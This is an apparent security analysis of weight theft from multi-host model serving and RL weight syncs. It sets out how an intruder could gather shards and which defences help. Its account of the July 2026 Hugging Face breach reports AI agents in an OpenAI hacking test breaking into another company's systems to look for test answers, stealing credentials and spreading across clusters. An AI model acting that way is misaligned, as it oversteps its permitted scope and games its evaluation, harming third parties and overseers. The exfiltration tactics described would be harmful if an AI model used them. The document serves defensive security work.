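Suppose a balancer reassigned all the experts at random every ten minutes, and each decode host held a sixteenth of them at any time. After n arrangements, the intruder would have seen a fraction 1 − (15/16)ⁿ of the experts, which is 36 percent after one hour and 96 percent after eight. Collecting every expert in all 58 layers would take a little over a day on average. The intruder would then have the whole model from one host, although the layout appears to require compromising at least 16.

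Some real balancers move a large share of the experts, though they don't assign them at random. *RoutePack* (2026), a study of expert placement during reinforcement learning, replayed recorded workloads through an adapted version of DeepSeek's balancer, which recomputes the whole arrangement each time. The balancer rewrote between 77 and 87 percent of the expert slots per rebalancing. A method that only repaired the existing arrangement left 87 percent of the experts in place on one model and 96 percent on another. These figures count moves between GPUs, including GPUs in the same host, so they overstate how quickly new experts would reach an intruder who controls a whole host.

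vLLM's *Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB)* describes two policies in DeepSeek's balancer. The first, which suits small prefill units, assigns groups of experts evenly to hosts, then makes the redundant copies within each host. Under this policy, the 72 copies on a prefill host would be 64 different experts and 8 duplicates, so the host would have 25 percent of the experts instead of 28. New experts would reach it only when the balancer moved a group from another host. The second policy, which suits larger decode units, can put a copy of any expert on any GPU, so an intruder who waits could collect more experts.

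Newer designs copy experts far more often. *ISER-MoE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sends copies of the busiest experts to other GPUs each time the model runs a layer. Each GPU has four spare slots for these copies by default. In tests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prefill throughput rose by 17 percent on mathematics problems and 7 percent on prompts for AI agents. The main tests used eight GB300 GPUs, which span two hosts in NVIDIA's racks, so experts stored on one host could be copied to the other within a fraction of a second. An intruder on one host would mostly receive popular experts, however, and might never see the rarely used ones. Peng and colleagues found that the four busiest of the 384 experts in a layer handled 13 percent of the work on average, compared with 1 percent if the load were even.

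*vExpert* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives every host a copy of every expert. Modern servers have a terabyte or more of ordinary memory, and much of it goes unused during serving. The team ran DeepSeek-V3.1, a later version of V3 with the same number of parameters, on eight hosts. A full set of experts took up 646 gigabytes of each host's ordinary memory, and the GPUs loaded extra copies from there as demand changed. This raised throughput by up to 20 percent over the best alternative they tested. But in this eight-host layout, an intruder on one host could steal the complete model by taking every expert from ordinary memory and the attention weights from a GPU.

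*Zepp* (2026), by contrast, describes a balancing system that swaps experts only between GPUs in the same host, so each host's set of experts stays the same. Its designers wanted to avoid slow transfers between hosts, but the restriction would also prevent an intruder from collecting new experts through rebalancing. However, the initial placement spreads copies of each expert over several hosts, so each host starts with more of the model for an intruder to steal than it would without those copies.

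DeepSeek also moved some hosts from serving to research and training at night, when fewer people used its service. Unless the company wiped these hosts when it reassigned them, an intruder who stayed on one could have seen parts of several models, or different parts of the same one.

### Smaller copies

Developers usually run a model outside the main service too. Researchers need copies to test its abilities, study its speed and look for faults, and a test with few users doesn't need 18 hosts. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* reports measurements of DeepSeek-V3 on a single server with eight H200s. DeepSeek-V3's weights were already public, but a developer who tests a secret model on one server also creates a single-host replica.

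At 4 bits per weight, a complete copy of V3 takes up roughly 0.34 terabytes, so it would fit on one of DeepSeek's 640-gigabyte hosts, even though the 8-bit version does not. An operator who makes a 4-bit version for cheaper serving or testing creates another target for theft, one that needs fewer hosts than the original.

A developer makes a distilled model by training a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. At 8 bits per parameter, a distilled model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on a single H200. A thief who steals it gets none of the large model's weights, but does get a working model with part of the large model's ability.

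### Requiring more than one host

An operator could forbid single-host replicas. It would set a minimum number of hosts for every copy of a valuable model, including test copies and 4-bit versions, and let each host read only its own part of the weights from storage.

A rule like this might not reduce a busy service's throughput. In V3, only 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer process each token, so a GPU works efficiently only when many users' tokens arrive together. Spreading the experts over more GPUs leaves more memory on each for conversations, so the service can handle more users at once. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports serving DeepSeek-R1 on 12 hosts with eight H100s each, using separate prefill and decode units and wide expert parallelism, with five times the throughput of plain tensor parallelism. But eight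 80-gigabyte H100s cannot hold R1 at 8 bits, so the comparison was probably with replicas that already spanned two hosts. The result shows that dividing a model widely can be efficient, but doesn't measure how much throughput a service would lose if single-host replicas were banned.

Extra hosts add little speed for a single user. On GB300 racks, vLLM measured 111 tokens per second for Kimi K3 on two hosts (8 GPUs) and 118 on four hosts (16 GPUs), a gain of 6 percent. Those hosts communicate over NVLink. Ordinary servers have slower links between them, and vLLM specifies InfiniBand for tensor parallelism across hosts, so the operator needs a fast network as well as a second server.

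Small deployments would bear most of the cost. At the rental price LMSYS assumes, $2.30 per H200 per hour, a server with eight GPUs costs about $18 an hour. A two-server minimum would raise the cost of even the smallest test to about $37 an hour. The second server's memory can hold more conversations or longer ones, but a team with few users may not need it.

A two-host minimum also gives only limited protection, because the thief needs just one more machine. Larger minimums reduce speed further. Wang and colleagues found that, with a conventional balancer, spreading V3.1's experts over 64 GPUs (eight hosts) instead of 32 (four hosts) reduced throughput by 11 percent because the load became less even. Their own system was 20 percent faster than that balancer on eight hosts, but it relied on keeping every expert in each host's memory, so an operator who used it to recover the lost speed would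 again have a complete copy on every host.

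## Sending new weights to serving hosts: Kimi K2

A host that serves a finished model can keep the same weights for months, but serving hosts used in reinforcement learning receive new weights often. They use the current model to attempt tasks such as mathematics problems, a program scores the attempts, and training hosts adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The training hosts then send the adjusted weights to the serving hosts, a step called a weight sync, because training works best on attempts by a recent version of the model.

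*FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a run in which the trainer sent about 260 gigabytes of weights to six serving engines after every training step. Other developers let the serving hosts fall slightly behind. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the attempts used for training can be at most ten steps old. Steps take longer at the largest scale, but syncs are still frequent. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, report 50 training steps within a day, or at least one every half hour on average.

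GPUs often sit idle during a sync. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Harvard, reports a production workload that spent up to 27 percent of its running time waiting for weights. Engineers have therefore redesigned the process several times since 2025. Their designs differ in how much of the model passes through each host, and published tests on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 let us compare them.

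### Broadcast: the whole model passes through every host

Moonshot trained and served K2 on the same hosts during reinforcement learning, with the two programs taking turns. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the training program moves its parameters to ordinary memory while the serving program generates attempts. The two programs divide the model differently, so the serving program cannot simply pick up the pieces that the training program left on the same host. Moonshot wrote a tool called checkpoint-engine to redistribute them. PyPI's *Checkpoint Engine*, the page for the public version, lists three stages:

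1. Each worker (the process that manages one GPU) copies its piece of the new weights into GPU memory.
2. The workers broadcast their pieces to one another, so every GPU receives every piece.
3. The serving program on each GPU copies out the parts it needs, and later pieces overwrite the rest.

Moonshot broadcast the full set of parameters to every serving host, regardless of how the hosts divide the model. It acknowledges that this moves several times more data than necessary, but the training and serving programs need no information about each other's layout, which makes both easier to maintain and test. Moonshot also found broadcasting faster than sending each host only what it needs, because the hosts spent less time coordinating and used more of the network's bandwidth.

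A full update of K2 takes less than 30 seconds according to the 2025 report, and about 20 seconds across thousands of GPUs according to PyPI. In tests with 8-bit weights, an update took 14.4 seconds on 16 GPUs and 16.0 seconds on 256. The design is attractive to an operator because updates slow down so little as the cluster grows.

In the 256-GPU test, each replica of K2 occupied 16 GPUs, or two hosts, so each host kept half the model. The other half passed through the host in pieces of up to 8 gibibytes. Each GPU has two buffers for these pieces, which together hold at most about 17 gigabytes, less than 2 percent of the one-terabyte model. An intruder who read the host's GPU memory once would get little more than half the weights, but could get all the weights in 16 seconds by copying every piece as it arrived.

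Copying half a terabyte in 16 seconds without disturbing the update would be difficult, but the intruder can spread the copying over many syncs. With 50 syncs, the intruder would need to copy only 10 gigabytes of the missing half each time. The stolen copy would then mix 50 successive versions of the model, but it would probably work almost as well as a single version, for the same reason that a copy with layers from different steps of an FSDP training run would.

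Checkpoint-engine can also leave weights in the host's ordinary memory, divided differently from those on the GPUs. Suppose a replica uses tensor parallelism across two hosts, with half of every matrix on each host's GPUs, and each host's ordinary memory contains half of the matrices in full. Each host then has half of the matrices in full and half of each remaining matrix, which is three quarters of the model, even between syncs.

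Moonshot's choice was common. In August 2026, *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, by Hao, Hegde and colleagues, described broadcasting as the standard method and listed its main drawback: "Every worker receives the whole model". With 8-way tensor parallelism, a worker keeps an eighth of each matrix and discards the rest. Jiang and colleagues explain that many frameworks send the whole model because sending less requires an exact map between the training and serving layouts.

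Jiang and colleagues used an internal framework at Meta for comparison, and it exposed even more of the weights. Each serving host assembled the full model in its ordinary memory before its GPUs loaded their parts, so an intruder could have found all the weights there.

The sending side can have a similar weak point. In the broadcast setup that Hao and colleagues describe, one training GPU sends the full weights to all the serving GPUs. That GPU's host may store only a small part of the model, but the whole model passes through the host during every sync.

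### Sharded transfer in vLLM

Hao and colleagues replaced the broadcast with a system in which each serving worker fetches only the parts it will keep. The workers prepare once, when the system starts:

1. The training workers compile a list of all the parameters and of which GPU has which layers and experts. One of them sends this information to every serving worker.
2. Each serving worker runs its normal loading program on placeholder matrices, which have the right shapes but contain no numbers. It records every cut and rearrangement, which gives an exact list of the parts it needs.
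3. The serving worker chooses a training GPU to supply each part, and both sides reserve memory for the transfer.

Each sync then proceeds one layer at a time:

1. The training GPUs join the tensor slices of the layer's matrices but leave the experts where they are.
2. Each serving worker requests the next parts on its list. The training worker cuts them out and packs them into a buffer, and the serving worker reads the buffer directly over the network.
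3. The serving worker converts the parts to its own format and writes them over the old weights.
4. Once every serving worker has finished with the layer, the training GPUs delete the joined matrices and go on to the next one.

The K2 test used 32 training hosts and 16 serving hosts, each with eight H100 GPUs. Each serving replica spanned four hosts, so there were four replicas. At 16 bits per weight, K2 takes up about 2 terabytes. In 7.53 seconds, a sync moved 7.9 terabytes, about one copy of the model per replica. That averages about 0.5 terabytes per serving host, or a quarter of the model. With a broadcast, each host would have received all 2 terabytes.

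An intruder on one of these hosts will only see newer versions of the same quarter, no matter how many syncs they watch. To get the full model, a thief needs four hosts, one for each quarter, or between six and seven of the 16 on average if they take hosts at random. Load balancing could weaken this protection by moving experts between hosts, but the new transfer system does not yet work with vLLM's load balancer.

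A smaller test used Qwen3-235B, a 235-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with two training hosts and two serving hosts. The ordinary broadcast took 64.72 seconds, and the first sharded version took 25.02 seconds. The sharded version sent each serving worker only its own part of the weights, but every training GPU first reassembled the complete matrices from all pipeline stages, so the whole model still passed through each training host.

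The second version joined matrices only within a pipeline stage and stopped gathering experts, which cut the time to 5.61 seconds. The layout suggests that each of the two stages occupied one host, in which case only half the model now passed through each training host. The final version overlapped the gathering, sending and processing, and took 3.49 seconds.

### LMSYS's peer-to-peer design

In April 2026, LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* described another sharded design for K2, which works with SGLang, a serving program similar to vLLM. The training GPUs in each pipeline stage gather all of that stage's weights, including the experts. Each training worker then builds a serving worker's shard in ordinary memory and writes it directly into the serving worker's GPU memory. With 8-bit weights, the sync took 7.2 seconds, compared with 53.3 seconds for a broadcast.

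LMSYS's serving replicas also spanned four hosts, so each host again received a quarter of K2, here about 0.25 terabytes. The training cluster had eight pipeline stages on 32 hosts, so each host stored about a thirty-second of the model. During a sync, every GPU in a stage gathered the entire stage, so an eighth of the model passed through each host. That is more than in vLLM's design, where the experts, which make up most of K2, stay on their training hosts until a serving worker fetches them.

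| Sync method tested with K2 | Size of the model | Hosts per serving replica | Weights received by one serving host | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, checkpoint-engine, 256 GPUs | 1 TB | 2 | All | 16.0 s |
| Broadcast, LMSYS's comparison | 1 TB | 4 | All | 53.3 s |
| Peer-to-peer, LMSYS | 1 TB | 4 | A quarter | 7.2 s |
| Sharded, vLLM | 2 TB | 4 | A quarter | 7.5 s |

These tests used different hardware and numbers of hosts, so the times are only roughly comparable. But they suggest that much of LMSYS's sevenfold gain came from replacing a slow broadcast, since the gain over Moonshot's faster broadcast is closer to twofold.

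The speed advantage can disappear for small models. LMSYS's method took 4.2 seconds to update a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 2.5 seconds for the broadcast. Operators who choose purely by speed may therefore keep using the broadcast for smaller models.

Peer-to-peer designs don't always limit what a host receives either. *When Shards Fly* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in the training framework veRL in which serving workers pass weights to one another. This reduces the load on the training hosts, but each worker still receives parts it doesn't need. In the paper's own system, each slice of the model travels only through hosts that will use it. WeightBridge, by Jiang and colleagues, follows the same principle. In tests on K2 with four-host replicas, it reduced the average time GPUs spent waiting by a factor of 16.6 compared with a broadcast and 5.4 compared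 with LMSYS's method.

Sharded transfer cannot protect a model that fits on one serving host. The run in *FlashNext-RL* used four GPUs for each of its six engines, few enough for one host to hold the whole model. Feng and Bertoncini ran each Kimi K3 serving engine on two B300 hosts, so an intruder on either host would get half the model from a sharded sync, but would get all of it if the operator used the single-host layout.

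### What a host receives and what it could request

Engineers developed these methods to save time and memory, and a system that normally sends a host one shard may still send others on request. In vLLM's design, each serving worker makes its own list of parts. An intruder who controls the worker could change that list and use the information sent out at the start to find which training GPU has each missing part. Hao and colleagues describe no check that a worker's requests match its place in the layout.

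LMSYS's training workers determine what to send, so an intruder cannot get another shard just by requesting it during a sync. But the training side builds its plan from what the serving engines report about their memory and layout, and LMSYS describes no independent check of those reports. WeightBridge also relies on each worker to report what it would load. A false report could therefore cause a host to receive the wrong shard, or more than one.

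An intruder has fewer chances to do this if the transfer schedule is fixed in advance. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a controller program that collects details from all the GPUs at the start and calculates a fixed schedule. The training GPUs then write the weights directly into the serving GPUs' memory, which took 1.3 seconds for models of K2's size. An intruder who arrived after the start could not change the schedule through the serving program, but might get another chance at a restart.

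Restarts are common in long runs, and systems that tolerate failures need to supply weights to returning hosts. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a serving system in which a new engine copies its weights from one that is already running. The source must have the right version of the weights and have generated text successfully with them. The system also rejects outdated engine identities. These checks prevent a new engine from starting with empty or old weights, but they would not necessarily stop an intruder who presents a valid identity.

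An operator could turn sharded transfer into a security measure by no longer letting the serving hosts decide which weights they receive. A separate controller would record which parts each host may have, and the training hosts would refuse all other requests. The transfer plan already contains most of the information the controller would need. This restriction would not work with a broadcast, because every host is supposed to receive all the weights.

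### Read access to the checkpoint store

Before its first sync, a serving host usually has to load weights from a stored checkpoint. SGLang's *Checkpoint Engine Integration* describes a faster way to load a model on several hosts, in which each host reads only a portion of the weights from disk and the hosts then exchange what they have read. In an early test, this method loaded DeepSeek-R1 on two hosts 20 seconds faster. Moonshot's K2 system also divides the reading, so the hosts together read the checkpoint only once.

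This division does not limit what a host can read. In SGLang's examples, the command on each host points to the same complete checkpoint, and the software selects which portion to load. An intruder who controls the host can ignore that selection and read everything the host's credentials allow. If those credentials give access to the whole store, compromising that one host exposes the whole model, however the sync is designed.

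Training checkpoints contain much more than a thief needs. Feng and Bertoncini put a full checkpoint of Kimi K3 at about 28 terabytes, or ten bytes per parameter. A thief could skip the optimizer state and copy only the working weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Reinforcement learning has given operators a reason to rely less on shared storage. Moonshot calculated that redistributing K2's weights through a network file system would require a total bandwidth of several petabytes per second. *Laminar* (2025), a study of a training framework, reports that just preparing a 4-gigabyte piece of a 32-billion-parameter model for storage took about 8 seconds. In systems like those *ModelLess* describes, new versions go straight to the serving engines and may never enter shared storage.

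Operators could therefore deny serving hosts access to the store altogether. SGLang can start a server with placeholder weights and wait for another program to supply the real ones. vLLM's sharded system sends current weights to a replica that returns after a failure. If vLLM's system also checked which shard each host was entitled to, a new serving host could start without access to the complete model.

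### Separate permissions or keys for each shard

If a host does need access to the store, the operator can give it permission to read only its own shard. The weights must then be saved in files that match how they are split across hosts. This is fairly simple with pipeline or expert parallelism, because each host holds whole matrices, which can go into separate files. With tensor parallelism, each host needs a slice of every matrix, so the operator must save the slices separately or have a trusted service cut them on demand. The operator must also update a host's permissions whenever it is assigned a different shard.

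Encrypting each shard with its own key and releasing only one key to each host would add protection if those permissions failed. An intruder might then copy the entire store but could decrypt only one shard. The same would be true of a stolen backup, a risk that Anthropic and Pattern Labs placed outside the scope of their white paper on confidential inference.

These keys would not protect weights that a broadcast delivers unencrypted. An operator could in principle encrypt each piece of a broadcast so that only the hosts that need that piece can read it. Every host would still receive all the data, but an intruder on one host could use only that host's part. However, encryption would take time, and it would make the training and serving programs depend on each other's layout. Moonshot chose broadcasting mainly to avoid that dependence.

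The key server would also become a target, because anyone who controlled it could unlock every shard. It would need a reliable way to identify the host requesting a key, such as attestation, which works only if attackers cannot forge it.

Part of the necessary technology exists. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a file format that encrypts each matrix with its own random key. A master key encrypts these keys, and the file can include rules about when a key server may release the master key. A program can load and decrypt only the matrices it needs, and the paper shows that the format works with vLLM.

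A single master key is a problem when hosts hold separate shards, because any host that has it can unlock every matrix. The operator would have to use a different master key for each shard or have the key server decrypt individual matrix keys. The number of keys is large but manageable. Qwen3-235B has roughly 37,000 expert matrices, so a host with half the experts would need about 18,500 keys, all of which the master key for its shard could unlock.

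Zhu and colleagues assume a trustworthy key server and do not study how keys are distributed. They do not describe a cluster in which each host can decrypt only its own shard. The accounts of these transfer and loading systems from Moonshot, vLLM, LMSYS and SGLang also do not describe giving hosts separate keys or read permissions for their shards.

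## Spread from one host to many: the vLLM flaw and the Hugging Face breach

Separate permissions or keys for each shard would force a thief to compromise several hosts instead of one. That is a serious obstacle only if the thief has to break into them one at a time. But hosts in a cluster share software, and they usually have the same administrators and the same scheduler, the program that decides which job runs on which machine. Many also use the same credentials. A weakness in any of these can give the thief access to every host at once.

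Suppose again that each host has an independent 5 percent chance of being compromised. Add a 1 percent chance that the attacker has something that opens all of them, such as an administrator's password. If the only replica is spread over n hosts, the chance of losing the whole model is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ.

The chance of theft is then about 6 percent with one host, 1.2 percent with two, and 1.0 percent with either four or 64. The percentages are only illustrative, but any weakness the hosts share sets a minimum risk that adding hosts can't reduce. In this example, the second host provides nearly all the benefit, and after that the operator can make theft much less likely only by reducing the shared weakness.

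### The vLLM flaw

When vLLM runs a model across several hosts, a primary host sends data to the secondary hosts. In May 2025, Oligo Security disclosed a flaw in how the secondaries handle this data, CVE-2025-30165. They unpacked incoming messages with pickle, a Python format that can include code that runs during unpacking. An attacker who controlled the primary could therefore take over every secondary. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the severity at 8.0 out of 10.

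The flaw affected only deployments that used vLLM's older V0 engine with tensor parallelism across several hosts. A replica on a single host has no secondary hosts, so it has no such link to attack. Splitting the model across hosts created the path between them.

The flaw lets a thief who reaches the primary host get into the other hosts as well. For a replica split across four hosts, each with a 5 percent chance of being compromised, this raises the chance of losing the whole model from about six in a million to 5 percent. For twenty such replicas, the chance rises from 17 percent to 64 percent. In both cases, the higher figure is the same as if each replica were on a single host.

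An attacker could use the flaw to move from the primary to the secondaries but not the other way, so a thief who landed on a secondary was worse off. But the primary typically also runs the server that receives users' requests, which makes it a likely way in. According to OSV, an attacker who could redirect traffic on the local network could also exploit the secondaries without compromising the primary.

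vLLM's maintainers decided not to repair the V0 engine. They explained that it had been off by default since version 0.8.0, that the repair would be "fairly invasive", and that they did not expect tensor parallelism across hosts to be common. They advised anyone who used it to put the hosts on a secure network. Models have grown since then, and vLLM's recipe for Kimi K3 now spreads tensor parallelism over two H200 servers. Current versions use the V1 engine, which does not have the flaw.

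The OSV entry, published in July 2026, repeats the decision not to fix the flaw but lists version 0.10.0 as fixed. The flaw probably disappeared with the old V0 engine, since Oligo describes the fix as replacing V0 with V1. Operators who still run V0 on versions 0.5.2 to 0.9.2 remain exposed.

### The same flaw in other serving software

Running different serving software on different hosts to avoid a shared weakness would be awkward, since the hosts of one replica have to work closely together. It also might not help much, because different software can contain similar flaws. In November 2025 Oligo reported almost the same unsafe pattern in vLLM, SGLang, and software from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and the start-up Modular. Oligo had first noticed it in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for building applications on language models.

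Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and traced it to copied code. SGLang's vulnerable file, for example, began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's software borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo sells a product that detects such attacks, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as widespread, but several developers confirmed it by issuing fixes.

Only some of the fixes protect against an intruder who already controls a host. Meta and Modular replaced pickle with formats meant to carry only data, so a compromised sender can no longer put code in a message this way. NVIDIA instead had the receiver check that each message carries an authentication code computed with a secret key. This stops outsiders who lack the key, but a host needs the key to take part in the cluster, so an intruder on that host could probably use it to send messages that pass the check.

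When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research system, was still vulnerable.

### An isolated network protects the group

Even without this flaw, communication between vLLM hosts is insecure by default. *Security*, from the documentation for vLLM 0.10.2, warns of this and says operators must put the hosts on an isolated network. vLLM uses PyTorch for some of this communication, and PyTorch's own security guide, which *Security* summarises, says these features are for internal use only. They send messages unencrypted, accept connections from anywhere and, for performance reasons, have no way to check who is authorised.

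Some operators don't follow this advice. Oligo found that thousands of communication channels of the type involved in ShadowMQ were open to the public internet, and judged that some clearly belonged to production AI servers.

If an operator does follow the isolation advice, the isolated network keeps outsiders away from all the hosts. It does much less against an intruder who already controls one host, because that host is a legitimate member of the network. vLLM recommends firewall rules that open internal channels only to trusted hosts, and a compromised host is usually still on the trusted list. An intruder inside the network therefore does not face a similar barrier at each host.

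Operators could encrypt traffic between hosts and make each host prove its identity with its own key. This would stop an intruder on one host from posing as another or reading traffic between two others. But the hosts of a replica would still have to accept data from one another many times for each token, so an intruder could still move between them through the software that handles this data.

### Hugging Face: from one worker to 41

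The vLLM flaw was a possible route between hosts, but neither OSV nor Oligo reports that a thief used it to collect a model. The breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, shows how quickly access can spread in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models with some safeguards turned off. The models ran as many separate agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps, and some of these agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

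The agents entered servers that process datasets. According to OpenAI's report, they stole credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. They did not steal sharded weights, but like a thief who holds one shard and wants the rest, they had to get from one compromised server to others.

The Hugging Face breach began in a worker, one of many identical programs that the company runs to process datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset made the worker run the attacker's code. Hugging Face manages its workers with Kubernetes, software that starts programs on the hosts of a cluster and gives each one an identity with certain permissions. An administrator of a Kubernetes cluster can normally start a program on any of its hosts.

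| Time (July 2026) | What the agents gained |
|---|---|
| 10 July | 14 users' credentials, found in a public dataset |
| 11 July | Production credentials from one worker, then the ability to run commands on a worker |
| Evening of 11 July | Commands on more workers, and full control of one host |
| Around midnight | A credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters |
| Early on 12 July | Full access to a host in a separate, connected cluster |
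| By 13 July | Commands on 41 workers in all, and credentials for the private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging |

The agents went from running code in one worker to administrative access and control of hosts across several clusters in under 13 hours. They were inside Hugging Face's systems for roughly two and a half days in total, according to skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a forum post that quotes a later account by the company.

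OpenAI counts 41 workers and also calls them pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. One host can run several pods, so the agents may have reached fewer than 41 hosts through the workers.

### How the access spread

The agents reached more workers mainly because all the workers ran the same software. A dataset that took over one worker could take over another, and separate agents reproduced the method on different workers. One agent also wrote a small control program, which the workers downloaded and which automatically fetched new instructions. Each additional worker then required little extra effort from the agents.

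The agents used stolen credentials to get beyond the workers. Shortly before midnight on 11 July, one agent used a compromised worker's identity to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that secret it could list about 54 Kubernetes destinations, and it gained administrator-level access to one cluster, at first only to view its contents. Hugging Face had divided its systems into separate clusters, but this tool connected them, and a program that processed datasets could read the tool's secret.

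Another agent took over a different worker but had less success. It obtained temporary credentials for the worker's host, which let it read information about that host and worker, but Kubernetes refused its requests for broader listings and stored secrets. Both agents had compromised the same kind of worker, and the permissions on their credentials accounted for much of the difference in what they could access. An operator who lets each host read only its own shard relies on requests for other shards being refused in the same way. The first agent's success suggests that the operator also has to check every other credential a host can reach.

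The agents also used stolen credentials to enrol an outside machine in Hugging Face's virtual private network, which let them bypass the network protections on the company's code repositories. An isolated cluster network could fail in the same way if an intruder stole a credential that admits new machines.

Agents compromised OpenAI's own systems in a similar way. On 19 July, agents in its research environment gained full control of a host and moved to other systems. In a separate test the same day, agents became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster and obtained access tokens for OpenAI's cloud-hosted secrets management service. OpenAI does not say that this service held keys to model weights, but an operator who encrypted each shard separately might well keep the keys in such a service.

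### Counting control systems instead of hosts

These cases suggest that it is more useful to count the separately controlled groups of hosts a thief must enter to get every shard than to count the hosts themselves. The minimum host counts, 16 for Llama 3 405B and 64 for DeepSeek-V3, equal the number of break-ins needed only if each host must be broken into separately. If one scheduler can start programs with full machine access on all the hosts, a thief who controls it needs one break-in for either model.

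An operator could raise that number by dividing a replica between two clusters with different administrators, credentials and schedulers. Neither cluster would hold the complete model, and nobody could start programs in both. This would protect against a stolen administrator account or a dishonest administrator. It would also be harder to run, because the clusters would have to start, update and restart the model together. If they exchanged activations through the same software, a flaw like the one in vLLM could still let an attacker move from one cluster to the other.

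In its lessons from the incident, OpenAI recommends several overlapping, independent controls because no single control should count as fully robust. It is also redesigning its research clusters on the assumption that an attacker may compromise any individual host or service. Splitting weights suits such a design, as long as the other controls stop an intruder on one host from commanding the rest.

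### More hosts, more chances of detection

The best argument for sharding is that it gives defenders more chances to detect a thief, even if the same method works on every host. Each intrusion can leave traces, such as an unusual login, a new program or a strange connection. If the defenders notice one intrusion in time, they can cut off access before the thief has all the shards.

If the defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing each intrusion, independently of the others, they have a 56 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of noticing at least one of 16. The table gives the result for other numbers.

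| Hosts the thief must enter | 1% chance of noticing each | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 4 | 4% | 19% | 59% |
| 16 | 15% | 56% | 97% |
| 64 | 47% | 96% | Almost 100% |

Poor monitoring of each host can thus add up to good monitoring of the cluster. A thief who takes hosts at random needs about 53 for Llama 3 405B and, at the same 5 percent detection rate per host, would have a 93 percent chance of being discovered. An attack that requires tampering with each machine by hand would give someone even more chances to notice.

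The Hugging Face case offers some support. Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, discovered the breach by connecting several signals. An intruder who touches more machines normally produces more signals, and Hugging Face's log of this attack contained more than 17,000 events.

The calculation assumes that each host's chance of detecting the thief is independent, but the hosts share weaknesses. They normally run the same monitoring software, and if it misses a technique on the first host, it will probably miss that technique on the sixteenth. If the software can't detect nine out of ten techniques and has a 50 percent chance of detecting the tenth on each host, the average chance of noticing an intrusion on one host is still 5 percent. But a thief who uses one technique throughout has about a 10 percent chance of being noticed over 16 hosts, instead of 56 percent.

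A thief who controls the scheduler may not need 16 intrusions, because one command can start a copying program on every host. Each host receives the command through the normal channel, so defenders may have only one suspicious event to notice, the theft or misuse of the administrator's credential. Stolen credentials cause a similar problem on individual hosts, because a thief's login with a valid password looks much like an ordinary one.

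Detection also has to come early enough. In its disclosure on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face said it had discovered the breach earlier that week. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July. By then they had had extensive access for more than a day. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

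Alerts help little unless someone acts on them. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Staff traced the scanning to a hacking test and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

These problems affect some kinds of monitoring less, such as honeypots. A honeypot is a decoy system that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, so any contact with it can raise an alarm, even if the intruder's technique is unfamiliar. A thief who needs many hosts and does not know which ones hold weights is more likely to hit a decoy, but one who has read the cluster's layout from the scheduler can avoid most decoys.

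Operators can also monitor the data that leaves the cluster. A thief has to take 810 gigabytes to copy Llama 3 405B, whether it is stored on one host or sixteen. Splitting it across sixteen hosts reduces each host's share to about 51 gigabytes, which could make an alarm on individual hosts less likely to go off. An alarm or a limit on the cluster's outgoing connection avoids this problem because it covers the total. If the connection allowed only one gigabyte an hour, copying the model would take about 34 days however the operator had divided it.

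### Which attackers sharding could stop

Who the thief is largely determines whether they have a method that works on every host, and whether they can stay hidden while using it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and capabilities. It pairs these classes with five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system at that level is likely to stop.

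| Security level | Attackers that it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable state institutions in their top-priority operations |

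Sharding probably helps most against the weaker classes of attacker. A criminal who breaks into one serving host through an unpatched program finds only part of the model and may be unable to reach the other hosts. The criminal may also want free use of the GPUs rather than the weights.

An insider, such as an engineer who administers the cluster or can read the checkpoint store, may have access to every shard without breaking into anything. RAND regards insiders as one of the biggest risks to systems at level 2, and much of what it recommends at level 3 aims to limit that risk, for example by reducing the number of people with access to weights.

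State attackers have the resources to look for zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. Since a cluster's hosts run the same programs, one zero-day may give access to them all. RAND also reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. That suggests the chance of noticing each intrusion is low, and it gives the attacker time to move slowly. In the table above, if the chance of detection is 1 percent per host, a thief who needs 16 hosts has an 85 percent chance of staying unnoticed, even when the chances are fully independent.

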